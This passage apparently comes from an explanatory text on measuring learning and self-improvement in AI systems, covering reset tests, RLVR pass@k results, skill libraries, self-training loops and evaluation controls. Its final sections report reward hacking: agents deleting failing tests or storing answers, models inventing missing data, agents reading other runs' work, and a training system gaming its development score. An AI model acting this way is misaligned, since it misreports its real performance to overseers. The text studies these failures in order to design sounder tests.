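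Generalization difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the exam departs from the practice. The calculation starts from the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. The difficulty is the amount of further code needed to turn these into a program that passes the exam, divided by the length of the passing program. If the shortest practice program also passes the exam, the difficulty is zero. In one of Chollet's examples, a system practises on two points on a line, −0.75 (labelled false) and 0.15 (labelled true). One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the exam point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

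Priors are the share of the passing program that the system contained before practice. Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives while practising, which Chollet adds up step by step. If a system absorbs everything useful in ten steps and the next ninety are repetitive, he counts only the first ten, but he counts all hundred for a slower system that needs them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.7, so its efficiency is 0.5. Both have acquired the skill, but the first did so twice as efficiently.

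Nobody can compute the shortest program for an arbitrary task, so the formula works better as a guide to designing tests than as a score. Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors on the same tasks, at the same level of skill, to see which needed less experience. For AI models trained on much of the public internet, priors are probably the hardest of these to control. If one coding agent learns to repair race conditions from 20 examples and another needs 5,000, the first agent's original training data may have included more race conditions.

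Chollet does not claim his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Whether or not it does, a test of skill and a test of learning ability measure different things.

### The reset test

Chollet's exam requires a frozen copy of the skill, and with an agent it isn't obvious what to freeze. A gain from practice can be stored in the agent's context, memory, skill files or weights. A tester can locate it by removing everything practice changed, then restoring the parts one at a time.

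1. Test the agent on a set of tasks before it practises.
2. Let it practise, and test it on new tasks of the same kind in the same session.
3. Return the context, memory, skill files and weights to their state before practice, and test again.
4. Restore one part, test, remove it, and do the same with the next part.
5. Transplant any part that helped into another agent that never practised, and test that agent.

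The following scores are invented. The coding agent tries 40 new bugs in each test.

| Condition | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Before practice | 12 of 40 |
| After practice, same session | 28 of 40 |
| After a full reset | 13 of 40 |
| After the reset, with only the skill library restored | 26 of 40 |

The full reset removed nearly the whole gain, and restoring the library alone brought most of it back. The agent has therefore acquired a skill, which is stored in the library. Without the library, the model is about as good at these repairs as it was before. With 40 bugs per test, chance alone can easily move a score by three in either direction, so the differences between 12 and 13 and between 26 and 28 are within chance variation. If restoring the library had left the score at 13, the gain would have been stored elsewhere, possibly only in the context.

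The test has to rule out some simpler explanations. The bugs must be new each time, because otherwise the library could just store the answers. A restored library also gives the model more text to work from and may lead it to spend longer on each bug, so the tester should compare it with one of equal length from unrelated work and set the same computing budget for both. Parts of the system may also depend on one another. For example, if the agent's memory records which skill file suits which bug, restoring either the memory or the skill files alone may do little, so the tester has to restore both.

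Extra computation can raise the same-session score even when nothing in the agent changes. For example, the agent might write twenty repairs and submit the one that passes the most tests. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling. They contrast it with test-time learning, which changes part of the system, such as its memory or some of its weights, and keeps the change for at least a while. A model can combine the two by answering a question many times, treating the most common answer as correct, and training on it.

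Han and colleagues include the reset in their grades of evidence for robots. At L0, the lowest grade, feedback improves the current attempt, but the robot discards the change at the reset. L1 requires a benefit in later, independent attempts. RoboMonkey, which samples several possible actions and checks them before the robot moves, can rescue an attempt without making the robot better at the next one.

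### Whether learning within the context is learning

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the agent in the example had kept no library, it would have scored 28 and then 13, and people disagree about whether it would have learned anything in between.

The case for calling it learning rests on what happens inside the network. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described "fast-weight programmers", in which a slow network, trained in the usual way, sets the weights of a second, fast network while it runs. At each step t the slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and adds their product to the fast weights W:

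W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

A later query q then retrieves a mixture of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query:

W(t) q = Σ v(i) (k(i) · q), summed over all steps i up to t

The second line is also the formula for a simple form of attention, the operation a transformer (the usual design for language models) uses to draw on earlier text. Reading the examples in a prompt therefore has the same effect as writing temporary weights. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, conclude that in-context learning is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The equivalence is exact for attention without normalisation. Most current models normalise the scores that measure how well a query matches each key, so for them the argument is a close analogy.

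The argument against counting this as skill acquisition is that the change does not persist. The temporary weights disappear when the context ends, so the next session starts from the same point as the last. Ren and colleagues themselves point out that the agent's fixed configuration still limits what it can do. One could add that the network is only carrying out a procedure it learned in earlier training.

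Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. Learning, as defined earlier, need not be permanent, so the change from 12 to 28 counts as learning while the session lasts. A reusable skill has to be available when a new task comes up, so an agent whose context disappears every evening no longer has the skill in the morning. If a product keeps one context going for months, though, there is little practical difference from a stored skill.

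The tester also needs to know what a reset leaves in place, as meta-learning methods show. RL² and MAML, the earlier examples of a learner and an improver, both prepare a network to learn new tasks quickly. A learned optimizer is a trained rule for updating another network's weights.

| Method | What earlier training supplies | What changes on a new task | What remains if that change is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
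| MAML | Good starting weights | The weights, by a fixed rule | The starting weights |
| RL² | Weights that encode a learning procedure | The network's internal state | The learning procedure |
| Learned optimizer | A rule for updating weights | The other network's weights | The rule |

In all three cases the reset removes the skill at the particular task but leaves the ability to acquire it again. A test score straight after the reset would not measure that ability, so the tester has to let the system practise again and count how many examples it needs. Han and colleagues recommend recording a learned starting point, an adaptive internal state and an inherited update rule as separate kinds of evidence, even though all of them improve adaptation.

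### New ability or easier access to an old one

A reset test can show that a gain lasted and where it is stored, but not that the ability is new. The system may already have been able to do the task, but only slowly or rarely.

*A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a chapter Dietterich rewrote from his 1986 paper, proposes a thought experiment for testing whether a system has acquired a skill. The system is given unlimited computing time both before and after learning. If it behaves the same way both times, learning only helped it use its existing knowledge faster, which Dietterich calls symbol-level learning. If its behaviour differs, it has gained knowledge.

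One of his examples is a program that decides whether one object can safely rest on another. At first it works through a long proof for each pair. After seeing examples, it uses a short rule that compares the weights of the two objects. The program is now much faster, but it could already answer every question before it saw the examples. By contrast, a database that contains the rule that all men are mortal can't work out that Homer is mortal, however long it computes, until someone enters the fact that Homer is a man.

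As with self-improvement, whether a system has acquired a skill depends on where we draw its boundary. LEX, a program that solved calculus problems, began with an exhaustive search and learned rules of thumb about which step to try next. LEX as a whole gained only speed, since with unlimited time it could already solve every solvable problem. But the component that stored the rules of thumb gained knowledge, because before learning it contained no guidance on which step to try.

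Allowing unlimited time makes the test very strict. A chess program that contains the rules could in principle work out perfect play, so no amount of practice against itself would add knowledge. But a program that needs longer than the age of the universe to choose a move can't play chess in any useful sense, so a practical version of the test has to limit the effort allowed.

For language models, researchers usually set that limit as a number of attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

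1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994, or about 99.4 per cent.

A model that nearly always fails a problem on the first try may still solve it almost every time if it can keep trying. This depends on the model's success rate on that problem, which a benchmark average doesn't show. A model that averages 2 per cent across a benchmark might solve 2 per cent of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case 256 attempts at each problem would solve no more of them than one attempt.

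This measure is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training method behind many recent reasoning models. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Many researchers believed that models discover new ways to reason through this training, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

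Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent but had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

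A model that tries a mathematics problem hundreds of times may get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little of their success. They also found that distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, did extend the range of problems the student could solve. That fits Dietterich's account, since the teacher's solutions bring in knowledge from outside.

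The replies mostly concern combinations of simpler abilities. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), two 2025 papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, reported that models may learn through RLVR to combine skills from their original training, while it remained unclear to what extent they can learn completely new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such combinations as new abilities, because training on simple steps that the model can already manage produces long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

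A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model solves it about 21 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it can now solve a problem that in practice it would never have solved before.

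*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the claim about range more directly by tracking the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. During standard training, a noticeable share of them became solvable, including some on a benchmark held out from training. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. The overall pass@256 score can therefore fall even while a model gains abilities. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model lacked an ability. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seemed newly solvable. A second round of 256 attempts by the base model would show how many of them it solves without the training.

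Work from later in 2026 has not settled the matter. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and its success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take the starting figure of 94.5 per cent as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That holds for most of the problems, but the rise of 2.4 points could also reflect a few new abilities, and it contrasts with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit can move if developers control the order of the training problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate as "fundamental and unresolved".

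This kind of training clearly makes rare successes common, and it probably also lets models complete combinations of steps that were out of practical reach. It is much more doubtful that it can teach an elementary step the base model never takes, because without an occasional success there is nothing to reward. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

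The distinction between creating an ability and making an existing one more reliable may matter less to users than to researchers. A system that succeeds 2 per cent of the time is of little use to someone who gets one answer and can't check it. If training raises that rate to 80 per cent, the system has acquired a skill in the sense used here, which includes doing reliably what it could do only occasionally before. But a developer who claims that training created the ability should also report how often the base model succeeds when given many attempts.

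### Skills stored in files

Many agents now store what they learn outside the model, where a tester can remove it and put it back. An early example is Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent that wrote its skills as short programs and added them to a library while the underlying model stayed frozen. Ren and colleagues describe a skill library as a structured store plus a policy for retrieving the right item, so a library can fail because its skills are bad or because the agent doesn't find them.

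Recent systems differ in what they store and in how much of the original model they still need. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists several for robots. RoboRSI turns sequences of tool calls that have proved stable into code, ASPIRE refines robot programs into a library, and ELITE stores strategies and retrieves those from similar procedures. In EmbodiedEvo, a coding agent practises each task in one scene, writes skills and lessons to files, and then works in new scenes with the files frozen. Bai and colleagues report that the files raised the agent's success rate from 8.50 to 30.17 per cent. They also report a positive transplant test, in which the same files helped two other models by 8.86 and 5.50 percentage points. These smaller gains suggest that part of the benefit depends on the model that uses the files, although the models may also have started from different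 levels.

Bai and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test in simulation. A strong model wrote a program for a robot task, tested it and repaired it. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on table layouts generated only after the freeze. On further new layouts, the frozen programs succeeded in 148 of 150 runs with no language model involved, and in 147 of 150 when a cheap model from another family called them. The model that wrote the programs took no part in these runs, so the skill was clearly in the programs.

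Bai and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of learning through practice. Only four of the seven tasks produced any frozen skill, and the reuse figures come from three of those skills. Five of the seven frozen programs came from first drafts that already met the targets, so for most of them the author model had the ability before it practised, and the procedure mainly checked and preserved its work. Repairing an earlier program worked better than rewriting it from scratch in all eight controlled comparisons. But when the researchers compared the repaired version with the best of an equal number of fresh attempts, it won five comparisons and lost three. Trying many times and keeping the best version can look like learning, and a test needs this kind of comparison to tell them apart.

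Ren and colleagues distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent itself. The difference affects the reset test. Restoring an object-level skill gives the agent back the ability to do the task, but restoring a meta-level skill may not, because the reset has also undone the change that the skill made to the agent. The agent then has to run the skill again before its score recovers. Some meta-level skills, like an installer, run once and leave a lasting change, so deleting them afterwards may not affect performance.

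### One model, two scores

Even without a skill library, the scaffold can determine how much a model appears to learn. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

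The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The headline scores also used different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the games and settings that both harnesses solved, so more computation doesn't explain the gap. In effect, the Standard harness partially resets Astra after each request,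 and Astra's notes left out much of what it had worked out.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, a gain that is still very large and is due to the new model. The further rise to 99.9 per cent is due to the combination of model and scaffold.

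ARC Prize also counts actions, a measure close to what Chollet calls experience. With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. By this count, it learns to play an unfamiliar game with less experience than most people need. The comparison does little to control for priors, although the games rely only on basic notions such as objects and counting. It also covers only learning within a game. To find out whether Astra keeps anything it learns, a tester would have to clear its notes and reasoning and give it the same game again.

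## Testing whether a system has improved its own performance

Self-improvement requires a retained gain in performance and, as in Mitchell's definition of learning, a gain is always relative to some measure. To check a claim of self-improvement, a reader has to identify the evaluator, who supplied it, and whether the system can influence it.

Most claims that a system has improved its own performance involve two evaluations, which reports often fail to distinguish. The first determines which changes the system keeps during the improvement, and the second measures the result afterwards. If a coding agent keeps every note that helps it pass a set of tests, and its developers then report its score on the same tests, the score mainly shows that the agent kept notes that help on those tests.

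A system can influence its evaluator without access to the evaluator's code. It may choose the tasks, write some of the tests, or learn which style of answer a judge prefers.

### The order of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that drive improvement by how far one can trust them.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | It confirms that a proof is valid, not that the theorem matters |
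| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A reward model, or a language model that grades answers | It has biases, and a system can learn to please it |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | A model can be confident and wrong |

Methods lower in the table are less reliable but work on more tasks. For example, a language model can give an opinion on almost anything, including a short story, which a proof checker can't grade.

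In the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. Some simple arithmetic suggests why. Let p be the share of proposed changes that are real improvements, a the evaluator's chance of accepting a good change, and b its chance of accepting a bad one. The share of good changes among those the system keeps is then

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

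Suppose that one in ten proposed changes is good and the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of the good ones. If it also accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones, about 91 per cent of the changes the system keeps are good. If it accepts 30 per cent of the bad ones, only 25 per cent of the changes it keeps are good, and later rounds build on the bad 75 per cent as well.

The formula treats b as fixed, but training pushes a system towards whatever its evaluator accepts, including the evaluator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that when a system optimises a learned reward model hard enough, the true quality of its output rises to a peak and then falls. Another 2023 study, by Zheng and colleagues, found that language models used as judges agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but are biased towards longer answers, answers in certain positions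 and their own output.

Chen and colleagues describe the order as a qualitative pattern they observed, not a measured law. Part of the pattern may come from counting only "demonstrated" gains, because a strong evaluator also makes a gain easier to demonstrate. If a system became better at writing essays by judging its own, the improvement would be hard to prove.

### Self-play

Board games have an evaluator almost as reliable as a proof checker, since the rules settle who has won. Samuel's checkers program used the results of games in the 1950s by playing one version of its scoring system against another. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, did the same for chess, shogi and Go with a neural network that started from random weights.

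For each position, the network estimates a probability p(a) for every possible move a, and a value v for the likely result. A search guided by these estimates looks several moves ahead and produces better move probabilities, π(a). AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way and records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training then reduces

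(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results. The sum pulls the network's immediate guesses towards the moves the search ranked highest. The next search starts from better guesses and so finds better moves.

AlphaZero generated all of its training games by playing against itself. People provided the rules and designed the network's architecture, the search method and the training procedure. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest.

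The outside opponent was necessary because a system that plays itself scores 50 per cent however strong it becomes. A win over an earlier version is better evidence, but it can mislead because the new version may have learned to exploit one weakness of the old version without improving against other opponents.

### Training on checked answers

Questions in ordinary language seldom have rules that settle who is right, but people can supply the correct answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such answers to let a language model train on its own reasoning. Their model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, and the procedure repeats four steps:

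1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the known one.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program removes the hint and keeps the reasoning.
4. A script trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and the new model starts the next round.

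Without the hints, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with worked examples alone and 72.5 per cent after the procedure. A copy trained to give the known answers directly, without reasoning, scored 60.0 per cent. This second comparison is more informative because both versions had the human answers, so the extra 12.5 points come from adding the model's own reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the procedure reached 10.7 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for direct training.

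Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best results. For CommonsenseQA, those results were on the development questions. Picking the best round this way probably inflates the figure slightly.

This counts as a limited kind of self-improvement, because the model generated the reasoning that made it better. People supplied the questions, the answers, the worked examples, the filter and the training script. The filter checks only the final answer. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the reasoning written with it then enters the training data. When Zelikman and colleagues had the model sample more varied attempts to collect more correct answers, it trained on more bad reasoning. On addition problems, its written working eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving.

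In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the questions and answer them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the output, and rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. As solver, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The interpreter then checks the answer.

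The solver's basic reward is 1 or 0, as in RLVR, with penalties for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success over several attempts at the proposed task:

- If r̄ is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − r̄.

A task that the solver always or never solves gets a reward of zero, because the solver would learn little from it. Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver rarely solves. A task it solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875, and one it solves half the time gets 0.5.

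People chose the interpreter, the three types of task, the reward rules and the training algorithm in advance. They also supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged. "Zero data" applies only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

Zhao and colleagues measured the results on human-written benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on the average of its coding and mathematics scores. The best comparison model, trained on problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

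Some of the benchmarks behind these averages are small. On one mathematics competition, a rise from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent means the model answered six of 30 questions correctly instead of two. But on a set of 500 problems, it went from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent, a gain of 93 correct answers, which is too large to be due to chance. The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The method raised the score of a coding model with 14 billion parameters by 13.2 points, but that of Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion, by only 3.2.

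Zhao and colleagues needed outside benchmarks for the same reason DeepMind needed Stockfish. The proposer keeps changing the difficulty of the tasks, so the solver's success rate could stay level while the model improves, or rise because the tasks got easier.

### Writing one's own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that gives the model more influence over its own training. After reading a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", for example a list of facts that follow from the text. A fixed script trains the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop keeps the self-edits that led to better answers and trains the model to write more like them.

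The model supplied the training text. People supplied the passages, the questions with their answers, and both training procedures. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the four main results were:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% |
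| The passage and the model's self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on its own notes raised the model's score from 33.5 to 39.7, so the notes were useful. The model then learned to write better notes, which raised the score to 47.0. This second gain came from a change in how the model produces training data, so it is relevant to whether one improvement makes the next easier.

The success rate of the self-edits on abstract puzzles rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. But Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, which they had chosen because the model could solve them with suitable training. They also found that as the model absorbed more passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

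### When the model is its own judge

All these systems had some check outside the model. Researchers have disagreed about what happens without one since Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). Chen and colleagues cite this paper for the finding, mentioned earlier, that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

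Chen and colleagues report that in a later experiment, DeVilling (2025) had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the ten rounds, though one outside check in the third round was enough to restore progress. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how often they were right, so it shows that repeated self-criticism adds less new information over time, but not that it makes answers less accurate.

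Work from 2026 has narrowed the original finding. Stav and colleagues found that unaided self-correction still helps somewhat when a task has explicit requirements that the model can check, such as a word limit, but helps less with open-ended reasoning. Tan, Zhu and colleagues studied literary translation with nine models and found that revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently. A reader who judged the revised translations by how well they read would have overestimated the gain.

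Two other results from 2026 challenge the pessimistic view more strongly. Lee and Liang improved a model's mathematics, science and coding by having it check its own solutions and training it on those that passed, without using known answers. Zhang and colleagues improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without checking them. These gains show that a weak signal can be enough for some improvement. One likely reason is that checking is often easier than solving, as when one substitutes a solution back into an equation. Another is that training can make a model more reliable at what it already often gets right. The gains don't refute Huang and colleagues, who studied models that revise their answers without further training.

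The second effect can raise a model's average score while making it worse on some questions. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. On the other 40 it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its average score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent. If training the model on its own most frequent answers, the method mentioned earlier, makes it always give those answers, its score rises to 60 per cent. But it now gets the other 40 questions wrong every time, and further rounds of training can't fix this because the model never produces the right answers to them.

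Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of fault in training that ties rewards to a model's confidence. Such training rewards confident mistakes too highly and so reinforces them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. A generator and an evaluator with the same blind spots are enough to cause it, even if the system isn't trying to cheat.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also narrow what it produces. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained this way over successive generations lose the rare parts of their original data and eventually degenerate, which they call model collapse. For example, a type of sentence that makes up one in a thousand sentences has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce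 that type again.

Shumailov and colleagues' finding applies to models that learn from their own output with nothing from outside to correct them, so it does not show that all self-training must fail, as is often assumed. STaR kept bringing in human answers and restarted from the original model each round, while Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter for outside correction. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops without any outside signal degrade, but that practical systems need not be closed in that way. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent degradation.

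A reliable test doesn't guarantee stable improvement either. Lin (2026) trained models to write code with a reward that depended on a real test. First-attempt accuracy rose and then collapsed within a run, sometimes almost to zero, and two standard methods for limiting model drift did not prevent the collapse. A report that gives only the peak accuracy from such a run describes a version of the system that existed only briefly, unless the developers saved it.

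### Controls for a claimed gain

A test can rule out most of the ways a score might exaggerate an improvement by using fresh tasks, keeping computing power equal, comparing results with and without the retained changes, and checking for lost abilities. Suppose a coding agent spends a month improving itself against a fixed set of bugs.

| Version | Bugs it trained against | 400 fresh bugs |
|---|---|---|
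| Before the month | 50% | 50% |
| After the month | 62% | 54% |
| Unchanged copy with equal computing power | not tested | 53% |

The reported gain is 12 points, but it falls to 4 on fresh bugs. The agent may have stored particular repairs or adapted to quirks of the training set. The new version also uses more computing power per bug. An unchanged copy with the same computing budget reaches 53 per cent, so the changes that the agent kept account for only one point of the gain.

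Even that point is uncertain. If the two versions work on separate random samples of 400 bugs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 400 + 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 points.

The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −6 to +8 points, so the agent may have improved substantially or got worse. Reducing the standard error to half a point would require testing each version on about 20,000 bugs.

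Giving both versions the same 400 bugs makes the comparison more precise without more testing. Most bugs then don't affect the difference, because both versions repair them or both fail. If the changed agent alone repairs 22 bugs and the unchanged copy alone repairs 18, the difference is still one percentage point. Its standard error is about √40 ÷ 400, or 1.6 points, which is too large to establish a gain of one point.

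Test tasks must be both new and inaccessible to the system. Bai and colleagues found that agents with command-line access read the work of other runs when nothing stopped them, so they isolated the agent that wrote their robot programs.

Equal computing power matters because extra computation can produce a large gain by itself. Chen and colleagues summarise a comparison of 34 ways of using extra computation on a question, in which the best gain was 7.1 points, with about 20 times the computation and no change to the model. The same problem affects trained models that write longer answers. Zhao and colleagues report that their model's answers grew longer during training, so a strict test would let the original model write as much before comparing the two.

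A tester also has to decide which computation to match. The control in the example matches the computation budget for each bug but leaves out the computation used during the month of practice. Practice uses computation once, while extra attempts use more on every bug, so practice becomes more worthwhile the longer the agent stays in use.

Comparing the system with and without the changes it kept shows whether those changes help, as the reset test does for skills. On SkillsBench, which tests the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, files written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while files written by language models gave no measurable gain.

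Bai and colleagues also compared two lines of runs. In one, the agent inherited its previous program and feedback on how that program had performed. In the other, it inherited only the program. Most of the advantage over starting afresh came from inheriting the program. The feedback seemed to add a little more, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only three runs.

Finding no effect also calls for caution. Bai and colleagues found no sign that an agent's own test runs improved its first drafts, but they note that their design could have missed an effect of up to about 14 points.

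The check for lost abilities has to cover more than the tasks the training targeted. Testing SEAL only on the latest passage would not show that its memory of earlier ones fades. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The model then gives more correct answers, but users have more trouble telling which ones to trust. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1, the model occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning, a side effect that no accuracy score would reveal.

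### Higher scores without improvement

A system exploits its measure when it raises the score without doing the task better. A coding agent can do this by deleting a failing test, or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. To guard against stored answers in their program-writing tasks, Zhao and colleagues showed the solver half of the input-output pairs and tested its program on the rest.

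This defence works only as long as the agent cannot see the hidden half. If the agent writes the tests itself, they may contain the same mistakes as its code, and a faulty program can pass all of them.

Exploitation also occurs when a system is under pressure to finish a task but has no test to pass. In SciIntegrity-Bench, a set of research dilemmas in which admitting failure is the only honest answer, seven leading models failed in 34.2 per cent of cases. When the data for a study were missing, all seven invented data. Some disclosed this, but an evaluator that counted completed studies would have credited all seven.

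The usual sign of exploitation is that the score used for selection keeps rising while an independent score stays flat. This happened in A-Evolve-Training (2026), a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. According to Chen and colleagues, versions of the model set records on the system's own development score while their external results did not change. The system detected the gap and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a version, which it could do only because it had an external score for comparison. The same gap can appear without exploitation when a system overfits its training tasks, so a tester has to examine what the system did to tell the two apart.

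Even an honest measure can leave the word "improved" undefined. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes CodeR1, a model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 coding problems. Compared with its starting model, it gained 5.0 points in coding and lost 3.5 in mathematics. People chose its training data, so this is not self-improvement, but the same problem arises whoever makes the change. If w is the weight given to mathematics, the overall change is

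5.0 × (1 − w) − 3.5 × w

With equal weights, the model improved by 0.75 points. If mathematics counts for more than about 59 per cent of the total, the model got worse. A company that sells a coding assistant and a school that wants a mathematics tutor could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the model improved.

An apparent trade-off can be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a general 7-billion-parameter model, its scores rose in mathematics and on two coding benchmarks but fell from 73.2 to 71.3 per cent on a third. That benchmark has 164 problems, so the fall amounts to three problems, a difference chance could easily have produced.

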